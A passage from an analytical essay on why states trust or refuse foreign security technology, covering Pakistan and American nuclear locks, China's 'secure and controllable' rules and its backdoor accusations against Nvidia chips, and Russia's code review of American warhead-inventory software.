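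The Pakistani account comes mostly from Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier and former director in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, Khan (2009) writes that Secretary of State Colin Powell offered Musharraf help with nuclear security in 2001. The division accepted training but declined any transfer of technology, which it thought would be intrusive or would endanger the programme's secrecy. Khan adds that Pakistan has accepted no further American help since then, "especially" permissive action links (PALs).

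Khan doesn't say that Powell's offer included a PAL, though his account can sound as if Pakistan refused one. He also lists American export law among the obstacles. The two accounts are consistent if Powell made a general offer, Pakistan ruled out foreign technology in its weapons programme, and Washington separately ruled out supplying a PAL. Neither account describes an American official offering Pakistan one.

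### The legal dispute

The Nonproliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan first tested in 1998 and never joined the treaty, so under the treaty's definition it is a non-nuclear-weapon state. According to Khan, American law allows the United States to share PAL technology only with the five recognised states. The United States had helped France and Russia with sensitive nuclear security matters, but both are among the five.

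Supporters of sharing could reply that Pakistan already had the bomb, and that a lock doesn't help anyone build one. This is a good argument for explaining how a lock works, but a weaker one for helping to install it, because American engineers would have to discuss the inside of a warhead with its Pakistani designers, and the Americans' advice might improve the warhead. Khan also raises the objection that a PAL might encourage its recipient to disperse its weapons, even though he comes from Pakistan, which would have received the locks.

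Washington had ways around the law if it was determined enough to use them. It lifted the sanctions it had imposed after the 1998 tests once it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although lifting sanctions is easier than reinterpreting a treaty. It could also have made the basic facts about PALs public. Lewis recalls that a friend argued for this in a newspaper in 1999, after Musharraf seized power in a coup.

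The law was probably not the only obstacle to giving Pakistan the locks. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the Clinton administration withheld the locks from it for fear of revealing American designs. The same fear might well have stopped a transfer to Pakistan even if the lawyers had approved it.

### A kill switch or a fishing expedition

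The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a paper on when states share nuclear safety technology with their rivals. Neil Joeck, a former American official who worked on South Asia, recalled that the Pakistanis feared a kill switch. Michael Krepon, an American expert on the region's nuclear weapons, described a different fear, that the offer of help was a "fishing expedition" for Pakistan's secrets.

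Pakistan would find a kill switch especially frightening because it relies on nuclear weapons to make up for India's larger conventional forces. The United States might want such a switch to prevent a nuclear war in South Asia, even if it had no plans to fight Pakistan. But if it blocked Pakistan's weapons while an Indian army was advancing, Pakistan could lose the war.

A hidden switch triggered by an American radio signal would have had little to act on in peacetime. Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist closely involved in the weapons programme, has said that Pakistan stores each weapon in three or four parts at three or four different places. The lock could still have had a flaw that made it reject the correct code under certain conditions, or a second code for American soldiers who had got hold of a weapon. In November 2001 the journalist Seymour Hersh alleged that a secret Pentagon unit was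 training to find and disarm nuclear weapons abroad and had explored plans for Pakistan. Khan cites Hersh's report among those that convinced Pakistanis they had to protect their arsenal from allies as well as enemies.

An offer of locks could be used to gather intelligence even if the locks contained no backdoor. Khan has said that the Americans asked for broad warhead designs so that they could make the lock fit, while the Pakistanis wanted only the general concept.

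The American request made engineering sense. A thief could cut a lock off the outside of a warhead and run a wire around it, so the lock has to interrupt the arming signals somewhere hard to reach. An engineer can't choose that place without knowing where the signals run and what surrounds them. But a 2014 press report citing Mubarakmand put the number of Pakistani weapon types at more than 15. If each type needed its own fitting, the Americans would have ended up with a fairly complete picture of the arsenal. Khan writes that no country shares such secrets.

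The best evidence that Pakistan feared a kill switch comes from Americans: Joeck and the officials who spoke to Sanger and Broad. Khan's 2009 article attributes Pakistan's caution to concerns about intrusion and secrecy and doesn't mention a switch. Pakistani officials may have feared one but not wanted to publicise that anyone could disable their weapons. At least one member of the public suspected the locks. In *Nuclear mistrust*, a reader's letter to a Pakistani newspaper, Jaaved (2013) suggested that Washington was using distrust to neutralise the nuclear programme and possibly wanted American PALs on the warheads.

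The American demand for weapon designs was probably the harder problem to solve. Pakistani engineers could have taken a sample lock apart to look for a hidden switch, though they might have missed one. But even if they had been satisfied that the lock was safe, the Americans would still have needed to know the design of the weapon it was meant for.

### Why Pakistan accepted fences and training

Sanger and Broad reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The money paid for simpler things than PALs, such as fences, sensors and training. CRS says the aid reportedly also covered ways to check staff reliability and prevent unauthorised use.

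Pakistan's Foreign Office objected the day after the article appeared. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the ministry described the cooperation as "rudimentary training and ideas", along with basic equipment for catching nuclear smugglers at ports and other exit points. It said Pakistan's red lines had always been clear. Air Commodore Khalid Banuri, a senior officer in the Strategic Plans Division, later said American access to the weapons facilities was one of them.

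The two governments' accounts of the aid don't quite match. American accounts include help with the security of storage sites, while Khan thought Pakistan unlikely to accept foreign-made sensors at any sensitive site. Both governments had a motive to slant their accounts, since the Bush administration wanted to show that it had made the weapons safer and Pakistani officials wanted to show that no foreigner had come near them.

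Pakistani leaders also contradicted one another. Musharraf told a journalist in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts insight into its command system and the security of its sites. That November, General Tariq Majid, the country's top military officer, said there was "absolutely no question" of letting any foreigner have sensitive information about the arsenal. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, an American intelligence official who had worked at the Department of Energy, admitted that Washington could see little of how Pakistan spent the aid, but he still called it "money well spent".

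A fence was acceptable because Pakistani soldiers can put it up themselves, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know what is behind it. Guards can find holes in it, and no defect in a fence can stop a missile from launching. Training is even safer from Pakistan's point of view, because officers can learn American methods abroad and decide at home which of them to use. In 2009 a Pakistani official said that his country reserved the right to "pick and choose" in this way.

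Sensors are a more difficult case, and their location matters. The maker of a radiation detector at a port could learn roughly what any port inspector would know. The same detector at the door of a weapons store could record when warheads move, and a hidden transmitter could send that record to the Americans. Khan therefore suggested putting American sensors at border crossings and on the main bridges over the Indus river system, where they might detect radioactive material or ordinary explosives carried by terrorists.

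A PAL would have been much more intrusive than any of this, because Pakistan would have depended on a foreign part inside the warhead when it needed the weapon to work. Banuri's red line concerned access to facilities, but a lock that needed warhead drawings would have crossed it even if no American visited a Pakistani base.

### Pakistan's own locks

The Congressional Research Service reports that former Pakistani military officials say their country has developed permissive action links for its warheads without American help. Khan (2019) is more cautious, writing in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* that Pakistani warheads "likely" have some codes built in when technicians assemble them. The weapon would work only after the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, had approved its use and the Strategic Plans Division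 had released the codes. Khan doubts that these controls are as advanced as those of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

It isn't always clear what officials mean by a code. CRS also reports that two or perhaps three people must authenticate the launch codes. Authentication can prove to an officer that an order is genuine, but unlike a PAL, it may not physically stop an officer from firing without an order.

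Keeping the weapons in pieces gives some of the protection of a lock, since a thief who breaks into one store gets only part of a bomb. But CRS notes that the core of an unassembled weapon may be easier to carry off, and that more storage sites give intruders more ways in. The protection also disappears once crews put the weapons together. Khan thinks Pakistan is very unlikely to send its weapons out in pieces during a crisis, because it might have to respond to a surprise attack. The quality of the codes would therefore matter most in a crisis, when assembled weapons were moving around the country.

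Outsiders can confirm very little of this. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2023) explains that Pakistan has never disclosed the size of its arsenal and that most details come from retired officials speaking for themselves. Satellite pictures can show a missile base, but not whether a warhead contains a lock. Even the status of whole missile systems is uncertain. The paper lists the Nasr, a battlefield missile, as deployed since 2013, but a former Pakistani official said in July 2016 that the country had not deployed such weapons.

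*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that the country's stockpile could grow to around 200 warheads by the late 2020s. Analysts can base such an estimate on Pakistan's launchers and on how much plutonium and enriched uranium it can make, but they have no comparable evidence for judging the locks on its weapons.

American officials have often expressed confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security, but that isn't good evidence about its weapon locks. Admiral Michael Mullen, the top American military officer, told the Senate in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal. Washington became more worried as Pakistan developed battlefield weapons. In 2016 a senior State Department official, Rose Gottemoeller, said nobody could make such weapons as secure in the field as in storage. If American officials withheld permissive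 action links (PALs) to discourage Pakistan from dispersing its weapons, the policy didn't stop Pakistan from building missiles that are useful only when dispersed.

Pakistan probably has some kind of coded lock. A country that can build a nuclear warhead can build a switch that needs a code, and its generals have their own reasons to prevent an unauthorised launch. The retired officials who claim a full PAL also have a reason to exaggerate, because the claim reassures foreigners and makes American locks seem unnecessary. Khan's lower estimate is more believable, since he usually defends the programme against its critics. But he may be inferring that the codes exist rather than reporting it, and he says that nothing public shows how sophisticated the command system is.

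Even a very good lock would not remove every danger, because generals who seized the government in a coup would probably get the codes as well. *"Trust Us" Is Not Enough in Pakistan*, a letter published by the Arms Control Association, pointed out that the country had been unable to protect its constitution from military coups.

### Which obstacle was decisive

Washington refused to supply a finished lock, so Pakistan never had to give a final answer. Pakistan would most likely have declined an offer, since it had already turned down technology transfers in 2001 and wouldn't reveal its warhead designs. The common story is roughly right about Pakistan's attitude but wrongly attributes Washington's decision to Pakistan.

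Khan says the Pakistanis did want the general concept. Explaining how a PAL works would not have put any American part in a Pakistani weapon or required Pakistani drawings. The obstacle to sharing the concept was on the American side, though it is hard to say how much of it was legal. The State Department's ruling is the best evidence that law mattered, and Sanger and Broad give it as the reason for the final decision. But officials who already feared giving away American designs had little incentive to look for a legal way to share them.

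Ding puts more weight on the technology and the people who work with it. He argues that wanting to make a rival's weapons safer isn't enough when the technology is complex. One government can explain a simple idea to another in a conversation, but sharing a complicated device takes engineers who can explain what the manuals leave out and who know each other well enough to discuss sensitive problems. Although American and Russian weapons scientists had spent the 1990s building such ties, American and Pakistani scientists had none, so Ding thinks a transfer to Pakistan was not feasible.

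Ding's theory explains quite well why goodwill after September 2001 didn't go further. The Americans' request for warhead designs looked like espionage because it came from near strangers. If the engineers on both sides had worked together for ten years, the same request might have started a negotiation. The theory also fits the aid that Pakistan did accept, because a fence or a training course doesn't require weapons scientists to trust each other.

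It is less convincing as an explanation of the American decision. The American scientists wanted to share, and officials overruled them on legal grounds before anyone had tried to fit a lock to a Pakistani warhead. Politics was also partly responsible for the missing ties. The United States had cut off military and financial aid to Pakistan in 1990 over its nuclear programme, and Pakistan kept its weapons work secret, so the two countries' weapons scientists had little chance to get to know each other.

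The theory also doesn't easily explain why Washington couldn't tell Pakistan how a lock works when Pakistan asked for the general concept. If complexity was the problem, a simple explanation should have been possible without close ties, as it had been with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Ding's argument does explain why an attempt to install American locks would probably have failed even with the lawyers' approval.

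## China's replacement of foreign technology since 2013

China has written its suspicion of foreign technology into published laws and standards, whereas Pakistan handled American offers of help case by case and mostly in secret. The Chinese rules cover products ranging from memory chips to office software. They describe in some detail what a distrustful buyer wants from a foreign product, though they don't mention safety tools for weapons. Several American companies have tried to meet those demands.

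### From Snowden to the Cybersecurity Law

In 2012 a committee of the US House of Representatives warned that China could spy through network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Chinese commentators raised the same concern about American equipment in China. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) recounts how they nicknamed eight companies, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, the "Eight Guardian Warriors" and compared them with the eight foreign powers whose armies once looted Beijing.

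In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began leaking documents about American surveillance. Documents published the next year showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers and had intercepted network equipment in transit to plant bugs in it. Chinese officials had good evidence for at least part of their fear. Graham Webster, an American researcher who had taken part in US-China talks, told a congressional commission in 2018 that the leaks had clearly intensified an existing concern.

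The phrase "secure and controllable", which Chinese officials had used for at least five years, became a concrete requirement in September 2014 in rules for banks' computer systems. Certain products had to be based on Chinese-owned intellectual property and use encryption that the Chinese government had certified, and suppliers had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. The United States challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2015, and China soon suspended them.

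The bank rules already mixed security with industrial policy, because reading source code might help a regulator find a backdoor, but knowing who owns the patents would not.

The National Security Law of 2015 again called for "secure and controllable" technology in crucial sectors. Foreign companies feared that Beijing would use this wording to demand encryption keys, source code and backdoors of its own, according to the Benton Institute's *Jitters in Tech World Over New Chinese Security Law*.

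Since June 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power companies, banks and government networks, to get a government review before buying any network product that may affect national security. Under the law as amended in October 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an operator that uses an unreviewed product, or one that failed review, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. A supplier that installs a malicious program pays at most 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. On a large contract, the buyer may therefore risk much more than the supplier, so it has a strong reason to avoid any foreign product that might fail review.

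### What "secure and controllable" means

In his April 2016 *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, China's leader, Xi (2016), called foreign control of core internet technology China's "greatest hidden danger". He also described something close to a dormant backdoor, a flaw that could lie hidden for years and then suddenly activate. But he rejected shutting China off. He wanted officials to identify which foreign products China could import if they were secure and controllable, which technologies it could absorb and improve, which it could develop with others and which it had to develop alone. He didn't say which products belonged in which group.

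The fullest official definition is in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), which says that a secure and controllable product protects three rights of its user:

- Under the data control right, the supplier may not obtain the user's data without authorisation.
- Under the product control right, the supplier may not control or manipulate the product over a network without authorisation.
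- Under the product selection right, the supplier may not exploit the user's dependence, for example by withdrawing reasonable security support, forcing an update or maliciously cutting off supplies.

The first two rights correspond to the fears of spying and of a kill switch. The third covers open pressure, such as the United States can put on foreign owners of the F-35 by withholding parts. The standard has no separate right covering false assurance, though evaluators are supposed to check that a product handles data and control as its maker claims.

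Evaluators score the product's development, supply chain and maintenance. They can make some requirements decisive, so that a product failing one scores zero and the evaluation stops. The standard's example is a processor that a court has found to infringe someone's intellectual property, if the maker hasn't resolved the infringement. Such a ruling gives little reason to suspect a backdoor. The supply-chain score depends partly on whether the supplier can keep delivering, which an American chip company can't promise while the US government controls its exports.

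### Who decides

DigiChina's *Interim Security Review Measures for Network Products and Services* (2017) translates the first review rules. Under these rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, set up a committee and an office to run the reviews. State-accredited organisations assessed the product, and a panel of experts then judged its risks and the trustworthiness of its supplier. Reviewers could use laboratory tests, site visits and background investigations. A supplier that thought an assessor had been unfair could complain to the review office or to other government departments, but the rules provided no independent judge.

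Broader rules replaced these in 2020. Reviewers now also weigh the risk of supply interruptions and whether the buyer has other sources, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Cybersecurity Review Measures*.

Officials have used several other phrases for the same idea. USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law* records that in November 2016 Zhao Zeliang, a senior CAC official, equated "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable". He denied that China meant any of them as a trade barrier. But it is hard to see how a foreign product could be indigenous, even if it is reliable and trustworthy.

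The American memory-chip maker Micron was the first big foreign company to go through a full review. The CAC announced the review on 31 March 2023 and failed Micron on 21 May. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying its products. The regulator cited serious security problems but didn't say what they were, so outsiders can't tell whether it found a real flaw. Micron was also a convenient target, because Chinese customers could buy memory chips from South Korean and Chinese companies instead, and the United States had tightened its own chip controls in October 2022.

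### Microsoft's source-code centre and government edition

Microsoft tried hard to satisfy the Chinese government by letting officials inspect its code. They had been able to see Windows source code since 2003, and in 2016 Microsoft opened a "Transparency Center" in Beijing where they could examine it in a controlled environment. The China Project suggested that such centres might let a company pass a Chinese review without handing over its most valuable secrets.

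Reading the code didn't end China's dependence on Microsoft. In April 2014 Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP, which many Chinese government offices still used. Their computers became less safe even though nobody had tampered with them. The next month China barred Windows 8, one of XP's successors, from new central government computers.

Microsoft then formed a joint venture with CETC, a state-owned Chinese defence electronics group, and in May 2017 announced a Windows 10 edition for the Chinese government. Agencies could remove features such as Microsoft's cloud storage, manage updates and the data Windows reports about itself, and use their own encryption. As described, the edition came close to protecting all three rights in the standard China issued the following year. The first customers included China's customs service.

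Beijing continued to replace Windows and other foreign technology. In 2019 the Communist Party's central office reportedly told state bodies to remove foreign computers and software within three years. A 2022 directive known as Document 79 reportedly gave state-owned companies until 2027 to replace foreign software. In December 2023 two ministries told government agencies to favour processors and operating systems that a state testing centre had approved as "safe and reliable". The centre's first list included only products from Chinese companies and did not include Windows.

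Chinese officials didn't say they had found a backdoor in the government edition of Windows. Several of the approved operating systems are versions of Linux, written by programmers all over the world, and some of the approved processors use designs that began in Britain or the United States. China was evidently willing to use foreign code and designs once a Chinese company controlled the finished product. The government edition of Windows couldn't meet that condition as long as Microsoft wrote the updates.

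### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China and made weaker than its best products to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July.

Meanwhile, American politicians were looking for ways to stop smugglers from taking more advanced chips to China. In May two members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required "security mechanisms" in high-end chips to detect smuggling. In July the White House's AI Action Plan proposed checking the location of advanced chips. One way is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. This check doesn't require the ability to switch the chip off.

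On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that their makers could activate with special signals. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of its H20 chip and submit supporting documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

The regulator's public case relied on statements by Americans and included no test of an H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it cited the lawmakers' call for tracking and unnamed American AI experts' claim that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "mature". The bill may count against the accusation, since Congress would have little need to require tracking in chips that already had it. However, the Action Plan referred to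 using "new and existing location verification features", and a suspicious reader in Beijing could reasonably ask which features already existed.

Nvidia denied the accusations the same day. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a kill switch in a chip would help hackers, and compares one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

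Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, because a dishonest company would have issued the same one. Its public opposition to a proposal popular in Washington is slightly stronger evidence, though it had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) noted that Reber had worked on cybersecurity for the US government, which probably made Beijing less likely to trust him.

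No public finding of a backdoor seems to have followed, but Chinese authorities privately discouraged purchases. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, warning most strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work. In September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

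Beijing then shifted its stated reasons away from backdoors. It argued that Chinese processors could match the H20, and some sources thought it was using the chips as leverage in trade negotiations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports*. By then Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% fee. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly received orders to block the H200 at the border. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say*.

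In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Beijing with President Trump. DIGITIMES Asia's *US clears Nvidia's H200 for China, but Beijing can still say no* (2026) reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. One obstacle was an unusual arrangement for routing the chips through the United States, according to Abdullahi, in *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*. The US government may have wanted this routing only to collect its fee, but Chinese officials who remembered the NSA's interception of shipments had reason to dislike it. During the same visit China blocked imports of Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 graphics card.

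Chinese companies have kept using Nvidia's technology where they can get it. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), researchers found signs in Chinese AI models in November 2026 that their makers had used Blackwell chips, a more advanced type that American rules restrict. These companies evidently worried less about a hidden switch than the regulator said they should, although a company training a chatbot would lose much less from one than an air force would.

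### American and Israeli security software

Security software is more like the drone monitor than a chip is, because it watches a computer's activity and can block whatever looks dangerous. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using such software from about a dozen American and Israeli suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. The authorities reportedly feared that the programs could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters relied on unnamed people briefed on the matter, so the order's exact scope is uncertain.

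The fear that such software could disable the computers it runs on also has some basis. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. It was an accident, but a deliberately harmful update could have done the same.

### American limits on Russian and Chinese products

The United States has reasoned similarly about its rivals' products. In 2017 it ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and in 2024 it banned new sales to anyone in the United States. Officials argued that Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services and that antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer.

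Newspapers reported in 2017 that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its program had recognised the NSA's hacking tools as malware and uploaded them for analysis, and that the company had deleted the files. Either account could be true, because antivirus software normally sends suspicious files to its maker.

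Kaspersky opened centres where customers could inspect its source code and moved some of its data processing to Switzerland, but the US Commerce Department still concluded that only a ban would be enough. Microsoft's openness achieved similarly little in Beijing.

The 2012 House report on Huawei said that Huawei had evaded questions about its ties to the Chinese state, but the report didn't publish proof of a backdoor. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment, and in 2022 regulators stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through the access points meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials didn't release their evidence. Britain's inspectors, who had read much of the code, blamed poor engineering for the flaws they found.

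The case against Chinese AI models is similar. Fedasiuk points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to help the intelligence services, and to the data that users send to Chinese servers. He also cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for similar American models. That test shows weak safeguards against criminals, which is a different problem from a backdoor. Virginia, Texas and New York have introduced their own bans, and bills in Congress would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Fedasiuk opposes a general ban, partly because anyone can download the models from dozens of places.

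Neither government has published convincing evidence of a backdoor in the products it restricts. Each argues mainly from what the supplier could do and what the supplier's government could order it to do. Brookings' *China as a cyber great power* observes that Chinese officials dismiss foreign worries about Huawei as a "lame excuse" while expressing similar worries at home about foreign technology.

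### Fear or protectionism

Some Chinese officials have admitted to protectionism. *China's Intentions*, a Cipher Brief interview with the American analyst Adam Segal, quotes an engineer at the Ministry of Public Security on the shift to domestic products: "it can't be written that way, so one calls it independent and controllable." The ban on an advanced graphics card also seems meant more to help Chinese chipmakers than to protect state secrets, although buyers can use such cards for AI.

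The warnings about the H20 were strongest for government and national security work, which protectionism alone doesn't explain. A government that only wanted to help Huawei sell chips would have cared at least as much about the big internet companies, which buy far more chips. In its warning, the Ministry of State Security recommended Chinese chips and operating systems for people in key confidential posts. Those people are a small market, so the recommendation also fits a real fear of backdoors.

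The block on the H200 is harder to interpret. Giving up a much better chip could show how seriously Beijing takes the risk of sabotage, but governments also accept worse products for years to build up an industry. The block could equally have been a bargaining move.

China's security and industrial motives are hard to separate because building a domestic industry also addresses one of the security fears, that a rival will cut off supplies. American export controls have made this fear reasonable, and inspecting products cannot relieve it. China would therefore probably continue the policy even if it became certain that every American chip was free of backdoors.

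### What this implies for an American safety tool

Chinese officials don't appear to have said publicly what their military would do with an American safety tool, so any answer has to be inferred from how China treats other products. The Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to separate rules, which are unlikely to be looser than the law's own.

The drone monitor would rate poorly under the 2018 standard because it reads the targeting data, can stop an attack, and would leave the drone's owner dependent on the supplier for updates. The supplier could honestly promise never to misuse the monitor, but couldn't promise that the US government would always allow the updates. If the Ministry of State Security doesn't want foreign chips in the computers of officials who handle secrets, the Chinese military is unlikely to want foreign code between a drone's targeting system and its weapon.

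The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that no government would let military-linked companies process sensitive data on foreign cloud services. A test suite that the Chinese military ran on its own isolated computers would raise fewer objections, though the military would still have to worry about what the suite left out.

China could refuse the finished tool and still be interested in safety, since it has asked for American locks for its nuclear weapons. Xi's speech allows for foreign technology that China can absorb and improve, and the approved versions of Linux show how this can work. The Chinese military would probably be much more willing to study an American monitor than to install it.

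The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) based its public case against Nvidia's H20 chip largely on remarks by American politicians and experts. If a senator suggested using safety software to ground Chinese drones in a war over Taiwan, Beijing could cite the remark as evidence against every American safety monitor, including those whose engineers had never considered the idea.

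## Russia's acceptance of American nuclear security equipment

Russia's defence ministry worried about American backdoors in the 1990s, as Chinese regulators did later. It still agreed to track its nuclear warheads with American software, on computers the United States paid for. Before installing the software, it sent experts to California to read the source code.

The United States paid for the equipment through Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), a programme Congress created in 1991 at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory and was breaking up, and the senators wanted to help secure and dismantle the weapons before somebody stole or sold one. The programme's main partner for warheads was the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defence ministry that stores, transports and guards them. In Scripps News'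 *This Russian Force Stands Between Putin And A Nuclear Strike*, Bill Moon, who managed much of the American work with the directorate, recalls that first meeting its officers was "like meeting a ghost".

The directorate's chief engineer, Sergei Zelentsov, attended talks in Washington in November 1991 and doubted that his country needed American assistance, according to Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey (2017), in *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

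### Blankets, containers and fences

The first American offer the Russians accepted was armoured blankets. Soldiers laid them over warheads on the trains that brought the weapons back to Russia from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A blanket has no electronics, so the recipient has little to inspect.

In January 1995 General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the directorate, asked for more complicated equipment, 150 armoured containers to protect warheads travelling by rail. He expected up to 2,000 warheads to travel this way each year and feared that terrorists might steal some. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the official history of the American programme, records that a British company built the containers, which had sensors to guard against anyone opening them. The warheads travelled inside these foreign containers but could work without them.

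That April the two governments signed agreements on storing and moving warheads, and the United States bought 50 km of triple fencing with microwave and vibration sensors. The directorate took the fencing to the storage sites and installed it without American help because it didn't want the Americans to see the sites.

Harahan writes that the Americans ordered the fencing from Tensor, a Russian manufacturer, so anyone who wanted to hide a listening device in it would have had to corrupt a Russian supplier. Even so, Digges (2002), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, quoted a source in the FSB, Russia's security service, who said that the American-funded shipments could be full of spy equipment.

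### The warhead inventory system

The directorate had no central database of its warheads. Each warhead had a paper "passport" that recorded every repair, movement and change of custody, and the storage sites faxed their figures to headquarters over secure lines. The directorate estimated that a complete audit would take two or three weeks, so Russia would have needed about that long to disprove a rumour that a warhead was missing.

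The fullest account of what happened next comes from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, which published the recollections of an American official whose Defense Department team worked on the project. The Russian inventory specialists were interested in computers but knew little about the available technology, and Russia had no strong computer industry. The specialists didn't know whether they could trust any Western product with such secrets.

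The Americans gave a demonstration in Moscow, using computers to simulate a control centre and several distant storage sites. They filled a database with invented entries based on unclassified history. The software came from Oracle, a California company. The United States proposed to supply the computers and application software. The Russians would design the details of their database and enter the real data themselves, so the Americans would not need to see any warhead records.

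The Russians still worried that the software might contain a bug or a backdoor that would let the West track their warheads, and that someone outside the building might reconstruct data from the faint signals that computers give off.

After weeks of negotiation, Oracle agreed to let Russia's best software experts examine its code in a clean room at its headquarters. CTR paid for their flights. The visitors had full access to the code but could not bring in any electronics or even pen and paper.

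The defence ministry continued its checks in Russia. It X-rayed the hardware, reviewed the software again at the code level, and certified each facility before it opened. According to Harahan, RNT, a Moscow technology company, received a contract in 1999 to help with this work. The ministry also supplied the encryption and secure communications.

The United States provided shielding for the walls around the servers to stop eavesdropping. American export law prohibited sharing the classified standards the United States uses for its own secure rooms, so the Russians got the best commercial material available.

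### What the checks could exclude

Reading the code in California could have exposed a crude backdoor. But the visitors had no electronics, so they couldn't run their own scanning tools or take a copy home for comparison, and a commercial database is far too large to memorise. They also couldn't be sure that the software delivered to Moscow was built from the code they had read, a problem that Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment never fully solved. The ministry's later review may have helped, but the Stimson Center account doesn't describe how thorough it was or whether the Russians compiled the software themselves.

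An X-ray can show an extra chip or an antenna, but not a small change inside a chip.

The encryption and shielding covered some of these gaps. A spying program in the database would have had to send its data out over links that the Russians had encrypted, or by radio through a shielded wall. The Russians could test the wall by switching on a transmitter inside and listening outside, which is much easier than checking a database line by line.

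The working routine gave further protection. Staff recorded each operation on a warhead by hand, took the paper to a separate building and typed it into the computer there. The computer needed no connection to the warhead, so a backdoor in it could not have disabled a warhead. A backdoor might have falsified or erased records, but the directorate could have checked them against the paper passports.

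A subtle flaw could still have helped a spy who got into one of the buildings, and an update could have introduced a new one after the review. But the Russians had made it hard to steal the whole inventory remotely, which was probably the threat they cared about most.

All this rests on American testimony. Harahan's passage on the inventory system mentions the Russian certification but not the visit to Oracle. He dates the Moscow demonstration to the autumn of 1996, whereas the Stimson account puts it in 1995, and the two differ on who headed the directorate in November 2001. Small errors like these are normal in recollections, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on a phrase like "full access".

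No Russian participant appears to have described the Oracle visit in public. Vladimir Verkhovtsev, a former head of the directorate, wrote about its work in a 2011 article, *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the security of nuclear weapons"). He gives international cooperation one clause in his discussion of the safe handling of warheads, and credits the ministry's centralised management with keeping Russia's arsenal under full control in the difficult 1990s. As a Russian general, he had reason to play down American help, just as the American officials had reason to emphasise it.

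### Growth and delay

In 1996 American officials expected the system to cover 30 sites and cost $22.6 million, but it eventually cost the United States about $115 million. According to the Stimson paper, the first phase covered 18 sites from 2000 to 2005, followed by 13 more and finally 11 at bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based long-range missiles. The directorate told the Americans that the finished system could audit the entire inventory in a couple of hours. Such an audit checks records, so someone still has to inspect the bunker to confirm that a warhead is there.

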